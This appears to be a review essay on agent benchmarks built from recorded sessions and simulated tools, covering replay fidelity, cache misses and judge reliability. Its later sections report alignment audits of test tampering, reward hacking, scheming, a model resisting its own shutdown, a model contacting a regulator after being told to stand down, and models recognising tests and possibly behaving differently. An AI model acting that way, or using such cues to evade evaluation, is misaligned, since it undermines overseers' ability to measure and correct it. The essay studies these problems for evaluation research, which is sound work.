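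Shi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that further repair can do damage. It could also be regression to the mean. They formed the groups using the same noisy scores they then compared, so cases placed in the top group partly by luck would tend to score lower the next time, and those in the bottom group higher. The rise of 0.29 in the hardest group is probably too large to be explained by luck alone.

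### How real are the rebuilt tasks?

The requests come from people who wanted the work done, which is an advantage over a benchmark made only of bug reports. The 300 candidates also closely match the measured traffic. On each scale, at most 2.3% of them would have to change category to reproduce the mix of all coding sessions, compared with 23% to 79% of a pooled set of SWE-bench tasks.

That match holds for the 300 candidates, but later screening removed more than half of them. The screening rules exclude trivial edits, simple lookups, set-up work, and tasks that depend on private data, remote systems or services that require a login. These exclusions make sense for a benchmark, but they remove some of the messiest parts of professional work. The task-type labels are also incomplete, covering only 7,590 of the 14,603 coding sessions.

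Inferred files are a deeper problem because a replay score of 1 can't show that the system recovered the user's file. Many different versions of payments.py share the same first 40 lines, and most would replay equally well if the recorded calls never touched the rest. The score shows only that the rebuilt project behaves like the original for the calls the first agent made. A new agent may open a file that the first one ignored and find invented code or an empty placeholder, which could put agents that explore differently at a disadvantage.

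The agent that writes the missing code has also seen the rest of the session, including the solution, so it could leave hints without copying any solution file. Reviewers found a file from the solution in 1 of 41 checked workspaces and no unsupported files, but subtler hints would be harder to spot. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some finished tasks lack core files even after human checks.

Using the same model to rebuild the environment and judge the replay adds another risk. If Opus 4.6 tends to overlook some kind of difference, it may leave that difference in the environment and then give the replay a high score. Repeated repair could make this worse because it aims to raise the judge's scores. Comparing a sample of those scores with human judgments or exact string matches would show how serious the problem is.

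A separate judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, grades the new agents' finished work on 11 aspects of quality, and Shi and colleagues compared its grades with human ones. On 56 calibration projects, it agreed with the human reference about whether an aspect was at least partly acceptable in 93.0% of gradings, close to the human annotators' 92.9%. On the full three-point scale, its weighted average agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.17, compared with 0.54 for the annotators. The annotators had an advantage because the person who set the reference had seen their scores. Still, the judge is much better at recognising unacceptable work than at distinguishing adequate work from good work.

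Models improved by an average of 10.05 percentage points when they revised their work using feedback based on the rubric. The judge graded the revisions with the same rubric, so some of the gain may come from tailoring the work to that rubric. A second attempt without feedback gave smaller gains, which suggests that the feedback helped. With Claude Code as the harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 19.28 points on average, but its score fell on 31 of the 129 tasks.

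For seven models with Claude Code, both before and after revision, the detailed score for implementing requirements is exactly 2.0 points above the score for running correctly. The score for presenting information is always 1.6 points above the one for interface and interaction. Separate gradings of 129 tasks would be very unlikely to produce identical gaps for every model. Perhaps someone calculated the detailed scores from broader averages. Until Shi and colleagues explain the pattern, the scores can't be assumed to be independent measurements.

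### What outsiders can check

The users explicitly consented to research on condition that their privacy was protected, and the researchers removed sensitive details before using the logs. The researchers have published the categories, their frequencies, the scoring rules and a few example prompts, but not the full set of sessions.

Outsiders can use this material to examine the scoring rules or apply the method to their own logs. Without the sessions, they can't compare an inferred file with the evidence for it, recalculate the replay scores or check the task labels. Removing sensitive details may also change names and paths in the recorded output, in which case replaying the affected calls wouldn't give byte-identical results even in the user's original environment.

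Publishing the replay score for each call and the number of observed and inferred lines in each task would show how much of each project is real, and would probably reveal little about the users. Checking the content itself would require an independent reviewer with confidential access, or volunteers willing to release their complete starting files and their logs. Researchers could hide the volunteers' original files, rebuild them from the logs and measure how close the reconstruction comes.

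## New agents in a recorded world: DynamicMCPBench

Trace2Eval rebuilds a user's files so that a new agent can run real commands on them. Outsiders can't rebuild a commercial data service, so evaluators may instead give new agents a recorded world made of stored results from an earlier run. The main weakness of a recorded world is the cache miss, which happens when a new agent makes a call that has no stored result.

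*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 models in recorded worlds of this kind. The recordings come from 121 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in fields such as finance, law, weather and software development. Others can run the same pipeline on their own servers to produce new tasks.

### How a live run becomes a task

1. A language model reads the tool descriptions of one or more servers and writes realistic user goals.
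2. An agent called the explorer pursues one goal on the live servers, while the harness records its calls and their results.
3. If the run succeeds, a model from a different family, the distiller, turns the record into a task. It writes a user request that names no tools and a list of checkpoints that any solution must meet.
4. A program scores the explorer's own run against the checkpoints and rejects the task if that run misses any of them.

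A checkpoint can require a successful call, with certain arguments, to a particular tool or to any tool on a list of equivalents. It can also require certain text in a tool's result or in the agent's final message. A task may forbid some actions, such as a destructive write, and may fix the order of two steps if one depends on the other.

Kamiński and colleagues call this scoring by effects. They want to avoid comparing answers with a stored answer, which can become outdated, for example when a stock price changes. They also want to avoid checking tool use against a fixed list, which penalises agents that solve the task another way.

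In DynamicMCPBench's worked example, a user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google, and asks for each company's latest ticker information, most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The explorer made eleven calls, which the distiller reduced to six checkpoints.

| | What the explorer did | What a new agent must do |
|---|---|---|
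| 1 | Called `get_tickers_info` for all three companies | Call the same tool with the same three symbols |
| 2 | Called `get_earnings` once per company, quarterly | Call the same tool with the quarterly setting |
| 3 | Called `download` for one year of prices | Call `download` or `get_price_history` for one year |
| 4 | Called `get_financials` once per company for yearly balance sheets | Call the same tool for a yearly balance sheet |
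| 5 | Called `get_financials` once per company for yearly income statements | Call the same tool for a yearly income statement |
| 6 | Wrote a summary | Write a final message that contains "Apple", "Microsoft", "Google", "fundamentals", "earnings" and "balance sheet" |

A new agent can meet these checkpoints in any order, and extra calls don't count against it. If it misses one checkpoint, the attempt fails. DynamicMCPBench reports pass^3, calculated from three attempts at each task.

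In this example, some of the explorer's choices have become requirements. Although "financial health" suggests balance sheets and income statements, the user's list doesn't include them, so an agent that fetched only the three listed items would fail checkpoints 4 and 5. Checkpoint 2 is lenient because, as printed, it names no company, so a single call about Apple seems to satisfy it.

Checkpoint 6 searches the final answer for certain words, although Kamiński and colleagues write that they never grade the final answer. The search doesn't test whether the comparison is correct. An accurate summary would fail if it didn't include the word "fundamentals", which the user didn't use either.

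### The same world for everyone, with fewer routes through it

When a new agent makes a call a, the harness looks for a recorded call to the same tool with similar arguments. If a* is the closest recorded call, r* its stored result and s a similarity score from 0 to 1, the rule is roughly

$$o(a) = \begin{cases} r^{*} & \text{if } s(a, a^{*}) \ge 0.75 \\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

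Neither this lookup nor the scoring uses a language model. Two agents that make the same call get the same result, even if they run a year apart. Because the threshold is below 1, an agent can also get the stored result of a slightly different call from the one it made.

Kamiński and colleagues describe a trade-off between determinism and agents' freedom to choose their own route, and they choose the comparability that determinism provides. Agents can reorder the recorded steps, repeat them or vary their arguments a little. But a call with no recorded counterpart returns an error even if the live server would have answered it, so an agent that takes an entirely new route fails.

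In checkpoint 3 of the worked task, an agent that chose `get_price_history` instead of `download` would get an error under replay, even though the checkpoint accepts the two tools as equivalent. By DynamicMCPBench's own rule, the recorded world accepts only equivalents that the reference run used, and the explorer used only `download`. Yet DynamicMCPBench presents this choice of tools as the core of the agent's freedom. Across the whole set, 15.5% of tool checkpoints list two or more equivalent tools, but this figure overstates how much choice agents have under replay. The framework also has a live mode without this restriction, but the ranking doesn't use it.

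### What the 24 models scored

The pipeline produced 1,845 tasks, and the designers tested models on 750 of them, 50 from each of 15 categories. Each model received the tools it needed plus eight distractors, half of which had the same names as the needed tools but came from other servers.

Pass^3 ranged from 7.2% for SmolLM3-3B to 51.2% for Qwen3.7-Max, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. The only models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the small Claude Haiku 4.5 (41.1%) and GPT-5.4-mini (25.7%), so the top score doesn't measure what the best agents of mid-2026 could do. Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on 58.9% of single attempts. Every attempt runs in the same recorded world, so the gap between 58.9% and 51.2% comes from variation in the model's own choices.

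Across all 24 models, pass^3 averaged 39% for tasks with a chain of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more. More than half of the models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and these small models pull the averages down.

Long chains are harder in any environment because the agent has to use more results correctly. A recorded world may add to the difficulty because each step can miss the cache, and small risks add up over a chain, as they do in re-executed sessions. If 5% of otherwise valid steps independently missed the cache and each miss ended the attempt, pass^3 couldn't exceed 0.95³, or 86%, for one-step tasks, and 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, for five-step tasks. Agents can often recover from an error, so the effect should be smaller in practice. Counting cache misses at each chain length would show how much of the decline comes from the recording.

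### Half of the failures looked like successes to people

Reviewers checked all 750 results from Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model the researchers ran locally. Some results had more than one reviewer, so they made 975 judgments in total.

| | Reviewer: pass | Reviewer: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer: pass | 488 | 26 |
| Scorer: fail | 230 | 231 |

The scorer's passes are much more trustworthy than its failures. Reviewers confirmed 94.9% of the passes, but they would also have passed 230 (50%) of the 461 results it failed. Overall, the scorer passed 53% of the judged results and the reviewers passed 74%. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer is conservative and say readers should treat the scores as lower bounds.

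To support its claim that the scoring is reliable, the abstract cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76, which measures how much reviewers agreed with each other about whether the scorer was right. Raw agreement between the scorer and the reviewers was 74%. Applying the same chance correction to the table above gives about 0.51.

A strict scorer could still rank models fairly if it were equally strict with all of them, but the human check covered only one model. Text checkpoints are a particular concern because missing text or evidence accounted for 49% of all unmet checkpoints, and the rate of such failures correlates almost perfectly with a model's score (r = −0.98). If many of these checkpoints are scored on the final message, as in the worked task, a model could lose points just for writing terse summaries.

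The human check probably also misses many of the failures caused by the recorded world itself. If an agent chose a sensible tool, received an error and never obtained the data, a reviewer would probably fail the run too. Running the same agents on live and recorded versions of a few servers that rarely change would directly measure how many failures the recording adds.

### Tasks that their own reference run fails

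DynamicMCPBench added the check in step 4 only after part of the set had been generated. When the check was later applied to the whole set, 104 of the 750 test tasks failed, meaning that an agent that repeated the explorer's run exactly would not pass them.

The flagged tasks were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every model. That ratio implies that about 21% of the remaining 646 tasks went unsolved, compared with 31% of the full set. Faulty tasks therefore account for a good part of the apparent difficulty.

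Kamiński and colleagues report that dropping the 104 tasks raises every model's score by about six points and leaves the order unchanged. The gain can't be that large for every model. Even if all 54 tasks that SmolLM3-3B solved are among the remaining 646, its score rises by only 1.2 points, to 8.4%. Only a model that starts above about 37% can gain six points this way, and just eight of the 24 models start that high.

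Passing the check shows that the explorer did what the checkpoints require, but not that the task is fair, so the designers also audited 100 tasks by hand. They judged 95 of the tasks valid as written, and 261 of the 264 tool checkpoints both necessary and grounded in the reference run. But they did the audit themselves without blinding, and they didn't measure how many valid alternative tools the lists leave out. Some otherwise sound tasks also fail because a file or database table they mention is missing at test time. An agent can also fail by asking the user a reasonable question.

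Models also wrote the tasks, which could favour agents that work like the model that wrote them. GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on tasks from its own family and 46.4% on the rest, enough to lift it from third place to second. But other models did worse on their own family's tasks, and the average advantage was only 0.5 points.

### Servers that keep working but change their answers

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that live servers change quickly. DynamicMCPBench re-executed 246 reference runs on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% returned exactly the recorded result. Almost all the others worked but returned something different, and 0.4% broke because an interface had changed or some stored state had disappeared. These percentages exclude another 320 calls that failed for unclear reasons.

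Exact comparison counts a new timestamp as a change, just as it does a new stock price, so more than 33% of the results might still be usable for the task. The match rate also varied widely by field, from 90% for developer tools to 58% for finance and 19% for science and health. The developer figure comes from only 29 calls, but it is plausible because published versions of software rarely change. Live scoring would therefore make a model's result depend on the date of the test and the fields its tasks came from, though the problem may be milder for tests of software agents.

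### Hiding the tools in a catalogue of 1,168

In the main test, each agent already has the tools it needs. In a separate experiment on 150 tasks, four models worked from the full catalogue of 1,168 tools. A retriever, a search program that compares the request with the tool descriptions, usually selected which tools the agent could see. The table gives success rates for single attempts.

| Tools shown | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen | Gap between best and worst | Tasks whose needed tools were all visible |
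|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed tools plus distractors | 37.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 16.7 points | 100% |
| 4 retrieved | 16.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 6.0 points | 36.7% |
| 8 retrieved | 21.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 9.3 points | 48.0% |
| 32 retrieved | 28.7% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 11.3 points | 75.3% |
| All 1,168 | | | 36.0% | | | 100% |

With eight retrieved tools, scores fell by 16 to 23 points, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 16.7 points to 9.3. Most of the loss came from the retriever, which missed at least one needed tool for more than half of the tasks. Across all retrieval settings, only one of 1,905 attempts succeeded when a needed tool was missing. Stronger models lost the most because they would otherwise have solved more of the tasks with missing tools.

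Having to choose from a large catalogue lowers scores much less. MiniMax-M3 lost only 8 points when it could see all 1,168 tools, though the researchers tested only one model this way, and each score has a margin of about 8 points. Distraction may not explain all of that loss. If these runs used the same replay as the main test, most of the 1,168 tools had no stored results for the task, so an agent that picked a suitable tool from another server would have received an error.

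### Other ways to handle a cache miss

An evaluator can answer a missed call with something other than an error. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It aimed to rescue ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of public web services, because only 44.4% of calls to those services still succeeded. Its server first looks for a stored result with exactly the same tool and arguments. If there is none, it tries the real service, and if that fails, GPT-4 invents a plausible response from the documentation and up to five stored examples. The server then saves the new response for later agents.

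With the final cache of 164,980 results, agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it found 97% of their calls there, and agents with newer GPT models found 76% to 91%. An intermediate version with 91.6% of the entries covered only about 35% of calls for both groups. The last 8% of entries therefore accounted for most of the hits, perhaps because they came from runs of very similar agents. Guo and colleagues say they are unsure whether the cache will work for future methods.

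Guo, Cheng and colleagues' later system, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), uses a model trained to imitate the services. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026) used a version of it to run 2,400 cases with agents that included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stores over 250,000 records for ten travel tools and retrieves similar records when a call matches none of them.

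In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a position between strict errors and free invention. They built 5,144 tasks from real runs on 240 MCP servers, mainly to train agents. One task asks whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first. The reference run looked up each domain, and the simulator stores both results.

If a new agent makes a call identical to a stored one, the simulator returns the stored result. For any other call, a retriever finds the most similar stored calls and a language model compares them with the new one. If the model judges the new call equivalent to a stored one, it returns the stored result unchanged. If the calls differ in a small detail, such as the output format, it writes a response based on the stored results. If they differ in meaning, it returns an error.

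| Outcome | Share of 124,765 calls |
|---|---|
| Identical call, stored result | 33.1% |
| Equivalent call, stored result | 18.4% |
| Small difference, new response from the model | 13.8% |
| Different meaning, error | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that, excluding errors, 78.9% of the responses agents received were exact copies of real output. Across all calls, including those that returned errors, exact copies made up 51.5%. All the calls came from one 4-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. A stronger agent might stay closer to the recorded routes or find more of its own.

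Here too, the simulator may reject valid new routes. To estimate this risk, Lu and colleagues had a model classify how far each call strayed from the stored ones. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls were exact matches, 10.4% deviated slightly and 13.8% substantially. In failed runs, 66.8% deviated substantially. They conclude that the errors fall mostly on calls that were wrong anyway.

The figures for successful runs show that an agent can leave the recorded route and still finish. But the contrast with failed runs doesn't show whether the failed agents' detours were sound, because agents that left the route would also get errors and fail if the simulator rejected good and bad detours alike. Sending a sample of the rejected calls to the live servers, or asking people to judge them, would show which ones were sound.

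The choice of models to run the simulator and judge the answers also affects success rates. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both roles, success rates rose by an average of 4.2 points. They changed both models at once, so it's unclear which change caused the rise. The trained agent's progress still followed nearly the same curve (correlation 0.961), so comparisons within one set-up seem safe.

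For software work, it is often better for the evaluator to run the missing call. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes a cache, used in training agents, that looks up the whole sequence of calls so far because an earlier edit can change a later result. If the sequence is new and no saved state is available, the system runs the whole sequence in a fresh sandbox and returns the real result.

| What happens on a miss | Used by | Effect on comparisons between agents |
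|---|---|---|
| Error, unless the arguments are similar enough | Kamiński and colleagues | The same call always gets the same response, but agents that work like the explorer have an advantage |
| Real service, then an invented response, saved for later | Guo and colleagues | More routes work, but responses depend on the test date and on which agent made the call first |
| A model adapts near matches and rejects the rest | Lu and colleagues | Harmless rewording costs less, but scores depend on the model in the simulator |
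| Execution in a sandbox | *TVCACHE* | New routes get real results, but only where the evaluator can run the tools |

An evaluator of coding agents can combine these policies by executing everything that touches the repository and using recordings only for outside services. Under any policy, evaluators should report each model's miss rate beside its score. If two models differ by five points but one had twice as many cache misses, the difference may come from the recording.

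## Simulated tools and whether models notice the test: Petri and EvalDetectBench

Stored results keep an agent close to the recorded route, even when a model adapts them to small differences in a call. If a language model generates every result, the agent can take any route, and the tools need no real system behind them. Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic (*Petri*, 2025), works this way. Researchers use it to look for misbehaviour such as deception or sabotage, not to measure skill at software work. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

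Simulated tools can return results with mistakes that no real system would make. A model that recognises a test from these mistakes may behave differently than it would in real use.

### An audit in a repository that doesn't exist

Petri uses three models: an auditor that runs the scenario, a target that is being tested, and a judge that scores the record afterwards. A researcher supplies a "seed", a short description of the situation to create. Suppose a researcher writes a seed to find out whether a coding agent will tamper with a test that it can't pass. If the audit is set in the Requests library and follows the steps in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, it might go like this.

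1. The auditor writes a system prompt for a coding assistant, declares tools such as `read_file` and `run_tests`, and writes a user's message about a redirect bug.
2. The target calls `read_file` on sessions.py.
3. There is no such file, so the auditor writes some plausible source code, and the target receives it as the tool's result.
4. The target edits the code and calls `run_tests`. The auditor decides whether the tests pass and writes their output.
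5. The exchange continues until the auditor ends it or reaches the turn limit.

A real environment computes each result from the agent's action and its own state. In Petri, the result is a draw from the auditor:

$$O_r \sim q(\,\cdot \mid A_r, H_r, s)$$

Here A_r is the target's call, H_r is everything the auditor has seen so far, and s is the seed. The formula has no term for the state of the environment, so a file has no fixed contents until the auditor writes them, and they stay the same afterward only if the auditor keeps track of them.

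### Rollback

The auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point. Only the auditor then has a record of the discarded branch. If the target refused a request, the auditor can try a softer version from the same starting point. Restoring the state is easy because the whole environment is text.

Rollback helps researchers find misbehaviour but makes its rate hard to interpret. If a target misbehaves with probability p in each of b independent branches, the chance of seeing it at least once is

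$$1 - (1-p)^b$$

With p = 0.1, this is 10% for one branch and 57% for eight. The real figure could be higher, because the auditor learns from each failed attempt. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) turned rollback off in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* to simplify measurement.

Petri logs the conversation as the target saw it separately from the auditor's reasoning and actions, so a researcher can check whether a surprising action followed a strange tool result. Petri can also cache the models' responses, with separate entries for separate branches even if their inputs are identical. But nobody can re-execute the tool calls, because there is no real environment to run them in. A fresh run from the same seed produces a different repository, and so does a run with a different target.

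Anthropic's first study averaged results over many such worlds, testing 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and the same five served as judges, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per target. Anthropic advises readers to compare scores between models rather than treat them as rates, because the level depends on which seeds the researchers chose. The judge in the current version also scores the audit itself, for example on whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario.

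### Files that contradict each other, and files that agree too readily

If the auditor has shown lines 100 to 160 of a file and the target then reads lines 90 to 150, the auditor has to repeat 51 lines exactly and invent ten more that fit. Later test output has to match any edits made before it. Anthropic warns that auditors may fail to simulate complicated software or large calculations.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), a model cited such contradictions among the signs by which it identified audits. The contradictions became slightly more common when the auditor could draw on real codebases, probably because it had more to keep track of.

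Simulated results can also conform to the target's expectations, because the auditor reads the target's message before writing the result. If the target writes that the bug must be in `rebuild_auth` and then opens that function, the auditor may supply a function with that bug, whereas real code could have shown that the guess was wrong. The auditor also has the seed, which specifies the behaviour being tested for, and could shape results to invite that behaviour. Anthropic had to correct early auditors that asked leading questions.

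Neither Anthropic nor Kissane and colleagues measured how often results follow the target's expectations, but the risk is a good reason not to use invented files to study how well an agent explores code. Making the auditor write the files before the target starts would reduce that risk but bring back much of the work that simulation avoids.

### Adding real material

To make audits more realistic in *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that can send an auditor's action back for revision before the target sees it. Anthropic reports that the two changes together cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion of a test by a median of 47.3%. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the classifier is optional and off by default.

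Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from, but the auditor still wrote every tool result. In each of their five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no code could pass. To measure realism, a judge model reads an audit beside a transcript of real use and picks the one that looks more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. Over 50 audits, real material raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

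Real files help less if the situation itself looks staged. In one scenario, the target learns that a new model will replace it and has a chance to prevent its own shutdown. Adding real material to this scenario left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the material raised it to 19.3%.

Petri's latest version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside a real coding harness such as Claude Code, with that harness's own system prompt and tools. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, Dish intercepts most tool calls, and the auditor still invents their results. The auditor can also rewrite details the harness inserts, such as the working directory, that could contradict the invented scenario. Ada, by contrast, has an artificial interface to real repositories.

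Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish and critique refinement. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four possible actions before each turn and revises each one twice, using feedback from a second copy of the target on what looks artificial. That copy then chooses the most realistic version. The table gives realism win rates before and after each change.

| Target | Critique refinement, 149 seeds | Dish, 24 coding seeds |
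|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10%, then 26% | 9%, then 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2%, then 7% | 2%, then 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1%, then 6% | 0.1%, then 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14%, then 23% | 1%, then 3% |

Combining the methods worked better than either alone in coding scenarios. However, a real harness removes only some of the signs of a test. The targets other than Sonnet still identified at least 97% of Dish audits when they saw them beside real transcripts.

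The target model helped write the refined audits and also judged their realism, so part of that gain may reflect that model's preferences. But separate judges also found that the targets expressed less suspicion, which suggests that the audits became more convincing.

Making the audits more realistic also meant losing some experimental control. Refined audits drifted from their seeds, especially with GPT-5.5, which took the audit's purpose into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Longer audits with rollback, using a similar amount of computation, revealed more misbehaviour but produced less realistic transcripts.

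### Starting from production conversations

Developers can avoid inventing the user and most of the situation by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next response. They counted misbehaviour in the new responses and compared the counts with the misbehaviour seen after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models.

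The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

Its largest error is relevant to simulated tools. The method predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking first found in GPT-5.1, per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Let r(X → Y) be the rate when model X continues conversations that came from model Y, and r(X) the rate in X's real use. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

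$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

The first factor measures how far the replay environment differs from the real one, for instance in how its tools behave. The second measures the effect of using conversations from an older model. Most of the largest errors came from differences in the environment. If the replay environment had matched the real one perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

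The main study excluded OpenAI's coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, and it regenerated only one response at a time, so it provides little evidence about long coding sessions. Studying those would require restored workspaces, such as those Trace2Eval rebuilds, or simulated tools, which Williams and colleagues found promising in a separate experiment.

### Telling a test from real use when asked

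The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures it by showing models finished transcripts and asking where they came from. The benchmark has 413 transcripts from evaluations, including SWE-bench Verified, and 333 labelled as deployment, many of them coding sessions that users published.

The researchers didn't have the users' computers, so they couldn't run the tools again. Replay here means only that a model reads the old calls and results in the conversation history; it can't make new calls. An agent in the middle of a task has seen less of the transcript, but it can look for more clues.

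After each transcript, the model answers up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark. If v_k is 1 when the answer to question k indicates an evaluation and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score over K questions is

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Suppose three evaluation transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two deployment transcripts score 0.6 and 0.2. The evaluation transcript scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

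The 12 models tested scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than older ones from the same company. The 12 do not include the strongest models of late 2026, but the trend suggests those would do at least as well.

Some of this success may come from how the collection was put together. Agentic sessions make up 44% of the deployment transcripts but only 24% of the evaluations, so a model that called every agentic session real and every chat a test would score about 0.60 without using any other cue. However, the deployment set also includes 20 red-teaming conversations, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad answers, and a model that reasonably called those tests would lose points.

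Scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. In a six-model comparison, this explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Regenerating up to the last nine messages with another model didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues devised a correction that raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, but the reported range of 0.76 to 0.89 doesn't include this gain.

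In the same comparison, the average P(eval) for real coding sessions was about 0.5, so the models often mistook real work for a test. In a separate analysis with different questions, Petri's audits averaged about 0.83, the lowest of the 13 benchmarks.

Some cues are explicit, as in a business task that told the model someone would grade its final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test, whereas GPT-5.4 judged the task practical because real work also gets reviewed. In Kissane and colleagues' audits, the judge model cited environments that were "too clean", unrealistic users and artificial pressure. Anthropic found simpler giveaways, such as messages dated 2024 in a test of a newer model, and simulated users who wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real ones. However, a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer.

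The wording of the question also affects the result. On transcripts from SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motivation was to measure performance, but usually said that the conversation came from a benchmark. Both answers make sense, because a benchmark task can be a real bug that someone wanted fixed.

### Noticing without being asked

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works on a task. Researchers usually look for unprompted awareness in what the model writes, including its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study in which, in 17% to 21% of audits, some models expressed suspicion that they were being tested.

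These rates are lower bounds on how often models notice a test, since a model may notice and not mention it. GPT-5.5 picked out the standard audit in 99% of pairs when asked, but very rarely voiced suspicion during a standard audit. It may not have considered the question during the audits, or it may have recognised the test without saying so.

In real use, models also sometimes say they might be in a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, both did so about 1% of the time. An evaluation should therefore aim for the rate in real use rather than zero. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated deployments came much closer to that rate than traditional evaluations did.

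### Acting differently

It is harder to show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. After OpenAI trained its o3 model against scheming, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that the model's growing ability to recognise tests may have affected this result.

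The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or suppressing signals related to test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. Because the task stays the same, it is easier to attribute the change to awareness. But the alteration may also affect other things, and these experiments don't show how often recognising a test changes behaviour in an ordinary run.

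Making the scenario more realistic has had mixed effects on models' behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with tests, even though the win rate rose about sevenfold. The judge could still identify most of the realistic audits, so behaviour might change only when a model is nearly certain it is in real use. With *Petri 2.0*, most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic thinks this is because the opportunities had become less obvious and the models missed them.

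Critique refinement increased concerning behaviour in both Claude models and Gemini, and reduced it in GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced much of this to changes in the scenarios. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took steps such as emailing a regulator after it found evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions. They more often placed harmful requests inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 tended to comply with those requests. Both models might have acted this way even if neither had considered whether it was being tested.

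### Are restricted tools a cue?

None of these experiments shows that a small set of tools leads a model to suspect a test. EvalDetectBench didn't vary the tools. In Kissane and colleagues' study, real system prompts and tool definitions made audits more convincing even without real codebases. This suggests invented prompts or tools can reveal a test, but the researchers changed both together, and they compared invented tools with real ones rather than small sets of tools with large ones. Dish likewise replaces the prompt, the tools and the harness's messages together.

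Restricted tools alone may be a weak cue that a model is being tested, because companies also deploy agents with read-only access, for example to review code. In Ada, the turn countdown and the instruction to distrust prior knowledge might be stronger cues than the missing shell. This is a guess, since Zhuo and Liu didn't measure evaluation awareness.

An evaluator could test whether an agent's tools affect how often it suspects it is being tested by giving it the same questions about the same repositories with Ada's tools and with a full shell, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The evaluator could count how often the agent voices suspicion in each condition, then have a second copy of the model label the transcripts that look like tests. To see whether behaviour also changes, the evaluator would need to measure something that both sets of tools allow, such as whether the agent claims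 to have read files it never opened. Otherwise, a difference in behaviour might only show that the agent with fewer tools could do less.
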